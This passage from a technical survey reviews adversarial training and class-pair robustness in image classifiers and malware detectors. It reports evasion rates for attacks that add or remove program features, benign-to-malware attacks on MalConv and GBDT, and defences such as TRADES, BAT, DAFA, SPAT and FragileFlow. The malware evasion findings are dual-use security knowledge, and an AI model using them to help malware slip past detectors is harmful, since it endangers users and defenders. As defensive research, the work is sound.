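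| TRADES | 56.3% | 54.6% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 40.6% | 35.6% |
| MART | 58.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% | 37.7% | 27.5% |
| HE | 60.7% | 50.4% | 34.5% | 17.6% | 47.9% | 23.0% |

HE drops from first place to last. Its robust accuracy falls by 10.3 points overall, with drops of 24.9 points on deer and 16.9 on cats but only 3.6 on horses. HE spreads its confidence evenly, which had left ordinary PGD without a clear direction. Its true robustness may be lower still, because no multiplier above 50 was tested.

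Switching to Temperature-PGD barely changes the results for the PGD-trained network. The network's accuracy on cats changes by 0.1 points, so its weakness on cats is real, and ordinary PGD had measured it about as well.

Under PGD attack, the later training methods seemed to improve robustness on cats, the weakest class, by 4 to 10 points over PGD training. Under Temperature-PGD, TRADES and MART are about one point ahead of PGD training, and HE is 7.6 points behind it. Most of the apparent progress came from PGD missing more adversarial examples on the newer networks. The later comparisons of class-weighting methods used AutoAttack, which is probably less prone to this problem because it combines four attacks.

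### Digits with a flat loss

Adversarial training can produce a network on which the attack used in training fails. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced how this happens on MNIST, where most pixels are completely black.

In one network trained against max-norm changes of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first layer learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. A max-norm attack of that size can't raise a black pixel above this threshold, so the network is robust to such changes. An attacker with an ℓ1 or Euclidean budget can raise a few pixels well above it. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to brighten.

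The network therefore had high accuracy against gradient-based ℓ1 and Euclidean attacks, but attacks that use only the network's decisions succeeded against it. This problem is known as gradient masking. Under gradient-based attacks in those two norms, the network's loss was lower than that of networks trained specifically against those attacks, although those networks were much more robust. In the inequality above, the left side was very low while the right side stayed high.

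Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against gradient-based attacks in all three norms, but these networks learned the same threshold. Their accuracy was only about 50% under the full set of attacks, even though separate networks handle each norm well on the same dataset.

### Robust to one change, open to another

Besides gradient masking, another difficulty is that robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple two-class problem. Each input has one number that is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class, and d noisy numbers, each with a small mean of +η or −η whose sign matches the class.

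If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the small numbers in an input of the positive class add up to 200 on average. A max-norm attacker who may change every number by 0.04 can lower that sum to −200, but can only lower the large number from 1 to 0.96. An ℓ1 attacker who may change the numbers by a total of 2 can flip the large number from 1 to −1, but can only lower the sum from 200 to 198. A classifier that relies on the large number therefore resists the max-norm attacker and fails against the ℓ1 attacker, while one that relies on the small numbers does the reverse. According to the theorem, no classifier can have an error below 50%, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

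A feature is robust only to particular kinds of change. For example, ear shape might still distinguish cats from dogs after small pixel changes, but not after an attacker rotates the picture.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a WideResNet against max-norm changes of 4/255, half the usual budget, and against one other kind of change. The other kind was either an ℓ1 change or a small rotation and shift, of up to 30 degrees and three pixels. "Either" in the table is the share of images that the network labels correctly whichever of the two changes the attacker picks:

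| Training | Max norm and ℓ1: average | Max norm and ℓ1: either | Max norm and rotation: average | Max norm and rotation: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Max norm only | 44.9% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| The other change only | 60.0% | 53.1% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, using every example | 62.5% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, using the worst example | 64.1% | 61.1% | 72.4% | 65.7% |

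The network trained only on max-norm changes labelled 71.0% of images correctly under a max-norm attack, but only about 19% under the ℓ1 attack and 9% under rotation. Training on max-norm changes together with either of the others recovered most of the lost accuracy. The network trained on max-norm and ℓ1 changes still fell moderately short, with 61.1% accuracy compared with the 66.2% that would be possible if robustness to one did not reduce robustness to the other.

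Training time grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, because each kind needs its own attack. The networks trained on two kinds also reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features robust to both kinds. If so, the effect would be greatest for class pairs with few robust features to distinguish them.

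An attacker can also combine different kinds of change in one image, for instance by using half the rotation and half the pixel budget. Combining max-norm and ℓ1 changes lowered the accuracy of the last network in the table only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining max-norm changes with rotation lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the networks had trained on both kinds of change.

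Tramèr and Boneh give no figures by class, but their averages suggest that mostly the same images are difficult under max-norm and ℓ1 changes. For the network trained on the worse of the max-norm and ℓ1 examples, the averages imply that about 61% of the images withstand both attacks, 33% withstand neither and only 6% withstand just one. Cats are also among the weakest classes both in max-norm tests and in the GF-Score results for the Euclidean norm. Cat and dog would therefore probably stay an open pair under several norms, at least when the network has trained for each of them. Determining whether an unfamiliar kind of change opens the same pairs or new ones would require pairwise success rates for both the familiar and unfamiliar changes on the same network.

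These results are from 2019 and involve a smaller budget than most later work, so current methods may handle several norms better.

### Malware that must keep working

In malware detection, the class pair that usually matters is malware to benign, and the altered program still has to work. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) models this by describing each Windows program with 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each system function the program might call. As with the PDF keywords, the attacker may add calls but not remove them.

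Even this restricted S is enormous, since every call that a program lacks doubles the number of permitted versions. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained the same small network on 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files, less the part they held back for validation and testing, with five different attacks supplying the training examples. Two of the attacks take gradient steps and then round the results to yes or no, with either a fixed or a random threshold. Two others switch features on directly, either several at a time or one at a time. The fifth is an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each network. Its last column estimates how many distinct malicious versions the network saw in training, relative to ordinary training:

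| Attack used in training | Evasion by the same attack | Evasion by the most successful other attack | Distinct versions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7% | 1.0 |
| Gradient steps, fixed rounding | 6.4% | 99.2% | 2.6 |
| Gradient steps, random rounding | 5.9% | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| Several features at a time | 7.6% | 68.4% | 3.5 |
| One feature at a time | 7.9% | 99.5% | 1.0 |
| Grosse and colleagues | 15.6% | 69.3% | 1.6 |

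Every network did well against the attack it was trained on, but four of the five did badly against at least one other. Al-Dujaili and colleagues identify the network trained with random rounding as the exception, though one attack still got more than a third of the malware past it. Every attack only adds calls, so the failures come from poor searches within S rather than from a new kind of change.

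The last column supports this reading. The network that saw the most versions had the lowest evasion under unfamiliar attacks, and the one that saw no more versions than an ordinary network had the highest. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just five networks and one of them (fixed rounding) clearly breaks the order.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only the malicious files in training, because makers of harmless software have no reason to want it labeled as malware. With random rounding, the share of benign files that the network flagged as malware rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, while the share of unaltered malware it missed fell from 8.1% to 5.7%. Their explanation is that added calls can make malware look like benign software, so a network that learns to flag the altered malware also flags some benign files. Protecting one direction of the pair therefore reduced accuracy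 in the other, much as in the two-class illustration of class weights.

### When the attacker may also remove features

An attacker may be able to rewrite a program so that it does the same harm without a suspicious feature. This takes more work than adding something harmless, but add-only training never covers it. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, tested both kinds of attack on an Android malware detector that uses the permissions each app requests.

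Training the detector on examples from the gradient attack with fixed rounding reduced that attack's evasion rate from 100% to 7.8%. The rate fell from 100% to 27.5% for another add-only attack, but only from 77.1% to 62.5% for an attack that uses a neural network to generate the changes. Two attacks that only remove features still succeeded every time.

The success rate of an attack that alternates between adding and removing features fell to 25.5%, which is odd because this attacker has more freedom than one who can only remove features. Perhaps the attack wasted steps on additions that the detector had learned to resist. The dataset has 398 apps, which leaves about 50 malicious ones for testing, so each accounts for about two percentage points. Even so, the detector's complete failure against the removal attacks is unlikely to be due to chance.

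### Detectors that read the raw file

Some detectors take the bytes of a program file as input instead of a list of features. Adversarial examples for these detectors have to be working programs, and producing enough of them for training and testing takes a lot of computation, as *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* points out.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, found that training with some types of attack made detectors more robust to other types. This result is more hopeful than that of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, though it holds only for some combinations.

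*Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (CPS-VO, 2023), a project report that covers the same study, adds that in most cases, training on a lower-effort version of an attack made the detector more robust to the full version. In the best case, the success rate of one leading attack fell from 90% to 5%. Data augmentation, which adds altered training files without searching for the ones that cause errors, didn't protect against the leading attacks. Training on a general gradient-guided attack from other fields with discrete inputs did improve robustness.

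A training attack that needs little compute can therefore be good enough if it searches in the same directions as the one that needs more. But the 5% is a best case against one known attack and doesn't bound what a new attack could achieve.

### Malware to benign and benign to malware

The reverse pair has its uses for an attacker too. If a detector flags harmless programs, it blocks legitimate software, and users may stop trusting its warnings. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, adapted existing attack tools to work in this direction and compared the two. They attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and GBDT, a detector built from decision trees:

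| Attack tool | Detector | Malware to benign | Benign to malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG, random changes | GBDT | 36.1% | 30.3% |
| MAB-Malware | GBDT | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| FGSM | MalConv | 42.2% | 31.0% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | 36.3% | 16.3% |
| PartialDOS | MalConv | 93.1% | 71.9% |
| FullDOS | MalConv | 56.0% | 97.6% |
| ExtendDOS | MalConv | 43.5% | 96.8% |

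The malware-to-benign direction is easier in five of the eight rows. Neither the tool nor the detector alone determines which direction is easier. MAB-Malware does better from benign to malware against GBDT but from malware to benign against MalConv, and the easier direction also varies among the MalConv results.

The last three rows also show how much a success rate can understate a detector's weakness. These tools alter an obsolete part at the start of the file. FullDOS can change everything PartialDOS can and more, so a perfect search would succeed on at least as many files. Yet PartialDOS produced about 2,850 malicious files that evaded MalConv, and FullDOS only about 1,140. Kozák and Jureček discarded files that the tools had left unaltered, so the rates come from different numbers of files, but this can't easily explain such a difference in absolute numbers. FullDOS probably searches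 badly in this direction. A defender who trained only on FullDOS's examples would miss many evasive files that PartialDOS finds.

None of these detectors had adversarial training, so the comparison is a baseline for the two directions. Repeating it on a detector whose adversarial training used only altered malware would show whether such training makes the reverse pair easier to attack.

### Searching again after retraining

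An attacker can switch to a different attack from the one the defender trained on. In *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023) restarted the search against the retrained model. They studied function detection, a step that often comes before malware detection. The model, XDA, reads a compiled program and labels each position as the start of a function, the end of one or neither. If it misses functions, later analysis may overlook the code inside them.

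They measured XDA with the F1 score, which is 1 when the model finds every boundary and reports no false ones. The attacker could only query the model and inserted short byte patterns that didn't affect how the program ran:

| Test programs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| With the known attack patterns | 0.198 | 0.938 |
| With four-byte patterns from a new search | – | 0.488 |
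| With three-byte patterns | – | 0.427 |
| With eight-byte patterns | – | 0.430 |
| Unattacked, compiled with modern security options | 0.924 | 0.810 |

Retraining almost eliminated the known attack, but a new search of the same kind brought the score back down to 0.488. Changing the length of the pattern made the attack slightly more effective. Retraining also lowered the score on unattacked programs by 0.114.

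XDA still scored higher than it had before retraining, when the original four-byte attack reduced its score to 0.198. The retraining was also weaker than adversarial training in the strict sense. Bundt and colleagues inserted patterns from a fixed collection found before retraining began, whereas PGD training attacks the current model at every step. Repeating the search throughout training might have made the model more robust, though each round would have required many more queries.

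## Training against particular class pairs

Some training methods take into account the class an input is mistaken for as well as its true class. The best of them make the weakest class considerably more robust with little loss in average robustness. But none has been shown to eliminate evasion between a vulnerable pair of classes, and most of the main results are for whole classes rather than pairs.

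### Trading dogs for cats

TRADES uses a single weight β for every image. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own weight, so that the loss on an image x of class k becomes

L(f(x), y) + βₖ · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) )

To protect cats, the weakest class in CIFAR-10, researchers changed only the weight for dogs. They chose dogs because 119 of the 200 cat images that an attack had caused to be misclassified as dogs became robust when dogs were left out of the training data.

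Lowering the dog weight from 6 to 0.5 makes training care much less about whether an attack can change the network's output on a dog image. The boundary between the two classes can then move towards the dogs, which gives the cats more room. Under Temperature-PGD, the robust accuracy of the two classes was:

| Weight β for dogs | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.6% | 34.1% |

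The network's resistance to attack rose 7.4 points for cats and fell 8.9 for dogs. The two classes are now almost equally robust, but the network resists slightly fewer attacks on them in total. Evasion is now harder for an attacker who can choose the source class, but easier for one who has only dog images.

Tian and colleagues also combined the lower weight with their white backgrounds and recorded where the 1,000 attacked cats ended up:

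| Predicted class under attack | β = 6 for dogs | β = 0.5 for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 403 | 435 |
| Dog | 136 | 84 |
| Airplane | 76 | 93 |
| Other seven classes | 385 | 388 |

Under attack, the network labelled 52 fewer cats as dogs, a drop of 38%, but it labelled only 32 more cats correctly. The other 20 got different wrong labels, mostly airplane. Even without an attack, the network labelled only 24 of these cats as dogs, compared with 59 before. Part of the protection therefore seems to come from the network predicting "dog" less often in general, which would also explain why dogs became less robust.

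### Balancing the source and the target

A class pair can be open to evasion because images of the source class are easy to push out of it, or because attacks tend to end in the target class. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured these two causes separately on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. It measured how easily images left a class by counting the very small PGD steps needed to change their label, and measured where attacks ended by comparing the distribution of labels after an attack with a uniform distribution. Classes were more robust when their images took more steps to leave, and less robust when attacks often ended in them. Pairs where attacks on each class tend to end in the other, such as cat and dog, would produce this pattern.

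Their method, BAT, tries to even out both quantities. It runs PGD for up to ten steps but stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. It keeps two versions of the image: the last one the network classified correctly, x₁, and the first one it got wrong, x₂. The loss is

L(f(x₁), y) + β · KL( f(x), f(x₂) ) + α · [ KL(U, f(x₁)) + KL(U, f(x₂)) ]

where U gives every class the same probability, and α and β are weights. The first two terms resemble TRADES, but each image gets only as large a change as it takes to cross the boundary. The term in square brackets draws the network's confidence near the boundary towards an even spread, so that attacks no longer have a favourite wrong class.

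BAT doesn't require a list of similar class pairs. But U doesn't depend on which classes are similar, so for an attacked image of a cat, the last term pushes the model toward equal confidence in "ship" and "dog".

These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, converted from error rates to accuracy. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, average | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
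|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.6% | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| FRL, 7-point limit | 84.9% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| BAT without the target term | 85.0% | 52.1% | 26.1% |
| BAT | 87.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

Without the target term, BAT is about as robust as TRADES. Adding the term raises robust accuracy by 3.6 points on the worst class and by 3.4 points on average. The worst class gained less on two other datasets. Its robust accuracy rose from 3% with TRADES to 6% with BAT on CIFAR-100, a difference of three images out of 100, and from 18.1% to 19.9% on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

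Some of the CIFAR-10 gain may disappear under a better attack. BAT rewards evenly spread confidence, the same property that made the HE network look far more robust under PGD than it was. Sun and colleagues based their main comparison on PGD and put their AutoAttack results in a supplement.

The comparison with FRL, which reweights whole classes, is also doubtful. With the 5-point limit, Xu and colleagues reported 30.5% for FRL's worst class, but Sun and colleagues measured 19.4%. If the higher figure is right, FRL protects the worst class about as well as BAT does, although BAT has the better average.

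Sun and colleagues also used plain PGD training to test whether the strong classes keep the weak ones weak. When they removed automobiles, frogs, ships and trucks from the data, the worst remaining class reached 19.5%, compared with 18.8% when all ten classes were present. When they instead removed birds, cats, deer and dogs, the worst remaining class reached 50.7%. The weak classes therefore apparently stay weak because of one another, not because they compete with the strong classes during training. However, each network trained on only six classes, and the smaller training set could have hidden some benefit of removing the strong ones.

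### Taking weight from a similar class

If similar classes cause the problem, it makes sense to take training weight from them and leave the other classes' weights unchanged. *DAFA* (distance-aware fair adversarial training) shifts weight between similar classes. Tian and colleagues made a comparable adjustment by hand for a single pair.

The next table compares DAFA with TRADES and with CFA, which adjusts the training settings for each class. "Running average" means the final network uses an average of the weights it had during training.

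| Training | Clean, average | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.1% | 48.9% | 20.4% |
| TRADES, running average | 84.0% | 50.6% | 22.2% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA | 82.9% | 48.4% | 29.7% |
| DAFA, running average | 83.2% | 50.6% | 30.0% |
| DAFA, CFA's form of averaging | 82.9% | 50.1% | 30.5% |

When both networks use a running average, DAFA raises accuracy on the worst class by 7.8 points and leaves average robust accuracy unchanged, but it lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

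Without the running average, DAFA loses about 1.6 images in other classes for each one it gains in the weakest class, compared with nearly five for CODAT and a little under three for ABSLD. This is the best evidence that taking weight from a neighbour loses fewer images for each one gained than taking it from every other class.

DAFA's gain looks somewhat larger because its TRADES baseline is low. TRADES scores 20.4% on its worst class here, but 24.5% and 25.9% in the AutoAttack comparisons by Zhi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, with similar averages. WAT and ABSLD reached close to DAFA's 30% in those comparisons, so DAFA's advantage over WAT is probably in the average rather than the worst class.

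### Weights that follow the closest class

Hou and colleagues' self-paced adversarial training (SPAT) sets the weights separately for each image, based on how close the network currently places the image to each wrong class. A fixed weight for dogs would be the same for a cat that looks like a dog and a cat that looks like a frog.

The network first scales its features and class weights to fixed lengths. The score for class j is then s · cos θⱼ, where s is a constant and θⱼ is the angle between the image's features and the weights of class j. A wrong class with a small angle forms a hard pair with the image. In the training loss, SPAT multiplies the scores as follows:

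true class i: multiply by 1 − cos θᵢ + b

wrong class j: multiply by cos θⱼ + b

where b is a small constant. Suppose s is 5, b is 0.2, and a cat image has a cosine of 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. The plain scores are 4 and 3.5, so the network labels the image correctly. The multipliers are 0.4 for cat and 0.9 for dog, which makes the scores 1.6 and 3.15. Training now treats the image as if the network had got it wrong, and keeps pushing cat and dog apart. If the cosine for dog were only 0.2, cat would still lead by 1.6 to 0.4, and the image would get much less attention.

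SPAT also changes the term that keeps outputs stable under attack. To the usual KL divergence it adds

Σⱼ [ fⱼ(x) · log( fⱼ(x) / fⱼ(x′) ) ]²

where fⱼ is the probability of class j. In the KL divergence, a rise in one class's probability can partly cancel a fall in another's. Squaring each part prevents this, so the network has to keep the similar and dissimilar classes in roughly the same relation before and after the attack.

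Hou and colleagues tested the pair multipliers and the stability term, separately and together, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.6% with neither, 56.1% with the multipliers only, 58.7% with the stability term only, and 59.6% with both. The multipliers deal with hard pairs more directly, but they improved robust accuracy less than the stability term did.

The advantage over other methods nearly vanishes under different attacks:

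| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.7% | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| MART | 54.9% | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| SPAT | 58.3% | 50.6% | 48.1% |

SPAT leads TRADES by 6.5 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack. SPAT fixes the lengths of features and weights as HE does, so its PGD figure probably has the same defect. The AutoAttack results also call for some caution, because PGD training scores 46.9% under AutoAttack but 45.7% under PGD with 100 steps, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

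With SPAT, 30.6% of attacked dog images are labelled "cat". Hou and colleagues compare this share only with that of an undefended network. Ordinary adversarial training would also reduce the share, so this comparison doesn't show how much the pair multipliers contributed.

### Aiming the training attack

BAT and SPAT still generate their training examples with untargeted attacks. A trainer can also choose the wrong class and attack towards it, as a fairness method called FAIR-TAT does. The attack then looks for the change δ* that makes the target t most likely, and the network learns to give the altered image its true label y:

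δ* = the permitted δ with the lowest L(θ, x + δ, t)

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]

Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with targeted attacks. For each image, they drew the target at random from the five classes closest to the image's own class in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. A pass through the data took about ten minutes, the same as with untargeted attacks, while ordinary training took one minute.

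Abreu and colleagues wanted the network's remaining mistakes to be mild, so that a home robot that misidentified an object would at least choose a similar one. This is almost the opposite of preventing evasion between similar classes. Targeted training alone didn't achieve their goal. Few targeted attacks succeeded early in training with a small budget, so they raised the Euclidean budget from 1 to 2.5, but that didn't help either.

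The version that worked labelled each altered image as half its true class and half the target class, and finished with 100 passes of ordinary training. On strongly altered images, more of the network's mistakes fell within the correct group of related classes. But training a network to label an altered maple as half oak weakens its defence against maple-to-oak attacks.

The experiment does not show whether targeted training with correct labels would protect a similar pair from evasion. It does show a practical difficulty with such training, since an attack that rarely reaches its target class produces few examples of the error the trainer wants to prevent.

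### A penalty on the confusion matrix

Training can also penalise patterns across the whole robust confusion matrix. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* adds a penalty on the matrix's spectral norm, calculated from the training data. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can increase a vector's Euclidean length.

Take four classes and a network whose only errors under attack are between cats and dogs. Columns are true classes and rows are predictions, with the correct predictions left out:

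| Predicted | True cat | True dog | True ship | True truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The length falls from 1 to 0.6, and no other list keeps a larger fraction of its length, so the norm is 0.6. A network that instead sent 10% of each class's images to each of the other three classes would get the same 30% of all images wrong, but its norm would be only 0.3. The list that keeps the largest fraction of its length would then be (1, 1, 1, 1), which becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

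The norm reacts to some kinds of concentration and not to others:

| Errors under attack | Average error | Highest pair | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class sends 10% to each other class | 30% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Cats and dogs swap 30%, ships and trucks swap 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Cats and dogs swap 60%, no other errors | 30% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Cats, dogs and ships each send 30% to truck, trucks send 30% to cat | 30% | 30% | 0.52 |

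The penalty would discourage a pair of weak classes, or a crowded class like the meadows in the hyperspectral scene. But when every class has the same error rate, the penalty is the same whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in mirrored pairs. It therefore mainly protects weak classes, and closes a pair to evasion only to the extent that the pair contributes to a class's weakness.

With K classes, the worst class's error is also at most √K times the norm. For ten classes, a norm of 0.3 guarantees only that this error is at most 95%. According to the paper, the penalty improved worst-class robustness in practice, both when added to plain adversarial training and when applied to the best existing robust models.

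### FragileFlow and predictions that almost fail

A confusion matrix counts a prediction as correct even if a wrong class scored almost as high. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) applies a spectral penalty that includes these near misses. The method is for adapting large pretrained models to tasks with a fixed set of answers.

For an altered input x′ with true class j, the margin Δ is the score of class j minus the highest score of any other class. The margin gate is

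g = 1 / (1 + exp( (Δ − γ) / κ ))

where γ sets how small a margin counts as fragile and κ sets how sharply the gate closes. The error-flow matrix then has the entries

M(i, j) = average over inputs of class j of g · p(i | x′)

for every wrong class i, with zeros for the correct predictions. Here p(i | x′) is the probability the model gives class i.

With γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, if an attacked cat image gets 50% for cat, 45% for dog and 5% for frog, its margin is about 0.1 and its gate is 0.86, so it adds 0.39 to the cat-to-dog flow. A second cat image with 95% for cat and 4% for dog has a margin of about 3.2 and a gate close to 0, so it adds only 0.0005. An ordinary confusion matrix would count both images the same way, because the model labels both correctly.

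FragileFlow adds the spectral norm of M to the training loss, along with a term that keeps the model's outputs stable when its weights and inputs change slightly. Li and colleagues justify it with a bound on new data. They imagine drawing the model's weights at random from a distribution Q, which they compare with a distribution P fixed before training. The largest column sum of M on new data, averaged over Q, is then at most

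√K · V + 2 · √( 2K · ( KL(Q, P) + 2K ln 9 + ln(2/δ) ) / m )

V is the spectral norm on the training sample, m is the number of examples in the smallest class, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

A column sum of M isn't an error rate, and nobody uses a randomly drawn model in practice. To connect the two, Li and colleagues need a stability condition: with probability at least 1 − ρ, a randomly drawn model's scores all lie within γ/2 of those of the model in use. The worst-class error of that model is then at most

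(1 + exp γ) / η · (largest column sum) + ρ

where η is the lowest value the gate takes for margins up to γ. With this gate, η is 0.5, so the multiplier is at least 4.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything in these experiments. One experiment adapts a model to 47 kinds of texture with 16 training images each. Even if Q and P were identical, the second term of the first bound would be about 70 (with δ at 0.05), but a column sum of M can never exceed 1. The theory gives a reason to try the penalty, but the evidence that it works has to come from the tests.

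Only the image tests used an adversarial attack. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to three datasets and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. The next table compares the model without the penalty and with the penalty in both the attack and the weight updates:

| Dataset | Attacked, average: without | Attacked, average: with | Worst class: without | Worst class: with |
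|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 22.7% | 22.3% | 0% | 0% |
| OxfordPets | 20.3% | 20.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Caltech101 | 64.6% | 64.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

At an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the flow it was meant to reduce, but the attacks succeeded almost as often as before.

The other tests covered three small language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues introduced typing errors, added distracting text and reformatted the questions. They didn't search for the changes most likely to cause an error, so these tests measure resistance to accidental disturbance, not to evasion. The classes are also answer options, so a weak pair may only mean that the model prefers one position in the list.

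On these questions, the accuracy of the worst option rose in 16 of 18 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average, but many of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding altered questions to ordinary training had a larger effect, an average gain of about 12 points.

### Naming the forbidden groups

Some classification errors don't matter to the defender, such as when a bank's face-recognition system mistakes one burglar for another. Lin and colleagues used this idea in a defence against their group-based attacks. The defender names a set of source classes S and a set of forbidden target classes T, and training tries to prevent only errors from S to T.

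Each training batch has two parts. The first contains unaltered inputs from all classes, and the network learns to label them correctly in the usual way. The second contains inputs from S, which the trainer attacks towards T with the MDMUL loss. For these altered inputs, the network minimises

κ · Σ over t in T of max(0, Zₜ − highest Z outside T)

where κ weights this loss against the ordinary one. Suppose the forbidden targets for a 60 km/h sign are "30 km/h" and "stop". After an attack, "30 km/h" scores 8, "80 km/h" scores 7.5, "60 km/h" scores 6 and "stop" scores 3. The loss is 0.5 κ, because "30 km/h" leads the best permitted class by 0.5. It drops to zero once "30 km/h" falls below 7.5, even though the network still misreads the sign as "80 km/h".

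This constrains the network less than ordinary adversarial training, which penalizes every wrong label. On traffic signs, Lin and colleagues gave a network 50 passes of ordinary adversarial training followed by 50 of their own method. The network resisted the braking attack better than all 100 comparison networks, with higher average accuracy on unaltered signs and no loss of accuracy on the target signs.

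For faces, they drew four random combinations of five burglars and five employees and trained a separate network for each. Their method took one pass, starting from a network that had already had five passes of an existing adversarial training method. The burglars wore patterned glasses and had to impersonate three different employees. They failed in the following share of cases:

| Combination | Existing method, 5 passes | Existing method, 6 passes | Group-based defence |
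|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 31% | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 55% | 97% |
| 4 | 73% | 68% | 84% |

The largest gain, 3.52 times, is for the first combination compared with the network trained for five passes. Compared with the network that had the same amount of training, the gain is 2.9 times for that combination and between 1.2 and 1.8 times for the other three. These ratios are uncertain, since a single extra pass of the existing method changed the result for the third combination from 84% to 55%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs of the employees stayed between 92% and 100%.

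The defence protects only against the attacks included in training. This phase of training uses no adversarial examples for burglars outside S, and it doesn't prevent an employee from passing as a burglar. In the traffic example, an attacker who wants cars to speed could still make the network classify a 60 sign as a 120 sign. A defender who expects several kinds of attacker has to include all their goals or train again for each, and including more goals leaves fewer harmless mistakes that the network can make instead.

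### Class scores and pair scores

These methods all use information about the wrong class, but their main results seldom give the success rate for one source and one target:

| Method | Main results by class | Main results by pair or group |
|---|---|---|
| Class-specific β | Robust accuracy of each class | Labels of attacked cats on white backgrounds |
| BAT | Worst class | – |
| DAFA | Worst class | – |
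| SPAT | – | Share of attacked dogs labelled "cat" |
| Spectral penalty | Worst class | – |
| FragileFlow | Worst class | Flow between classes, reduced to two norms |
| Group-based defence | Clean accuracy of target classes | Success of attacks from S to T |

The class-pair figures for β and SPAT come from untargeted attacks, so a targeted attack would do at least as well. Only Lin and colleagues tried every forbidden target.

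None of these results shows a class pair fully closed to evasion. After BAT, the network still mislabels 70.3% of attacked images in its worst class. These errors fall among nine wrong classes, so at least one of those classes receives at least 7.8% of the attacked images. The lowest rate of cats mislabeled as dogs is 8.4%, which Tian and colleagues recorded with white backgrounds and with worse results for dogs.

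The group-based defence reached 100%, after rounding, on the fourth combination when each burglar could impersonate only one employee. But the vault opens only for three different employees, so the defence would still score 100% even if the burglars impersonated the same two every time.
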